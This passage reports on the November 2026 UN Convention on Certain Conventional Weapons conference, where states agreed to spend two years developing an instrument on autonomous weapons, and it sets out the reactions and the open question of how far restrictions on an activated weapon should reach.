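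States discussed the issue in November 2026 at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two years developing an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead. The experts will recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol.

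*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as "watered-down".

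The experts will have to decide what the restrictions should require of a weapon once someone has switched it on. If the restrictions limit only where and for how long it can operate, it could fire at anything within those limits that fits its target profile. The restrictions could also require the weapon to end an engagement when the facts no longer match what its operator intended. This would extend the American directive's rule on time and area to the target itself.
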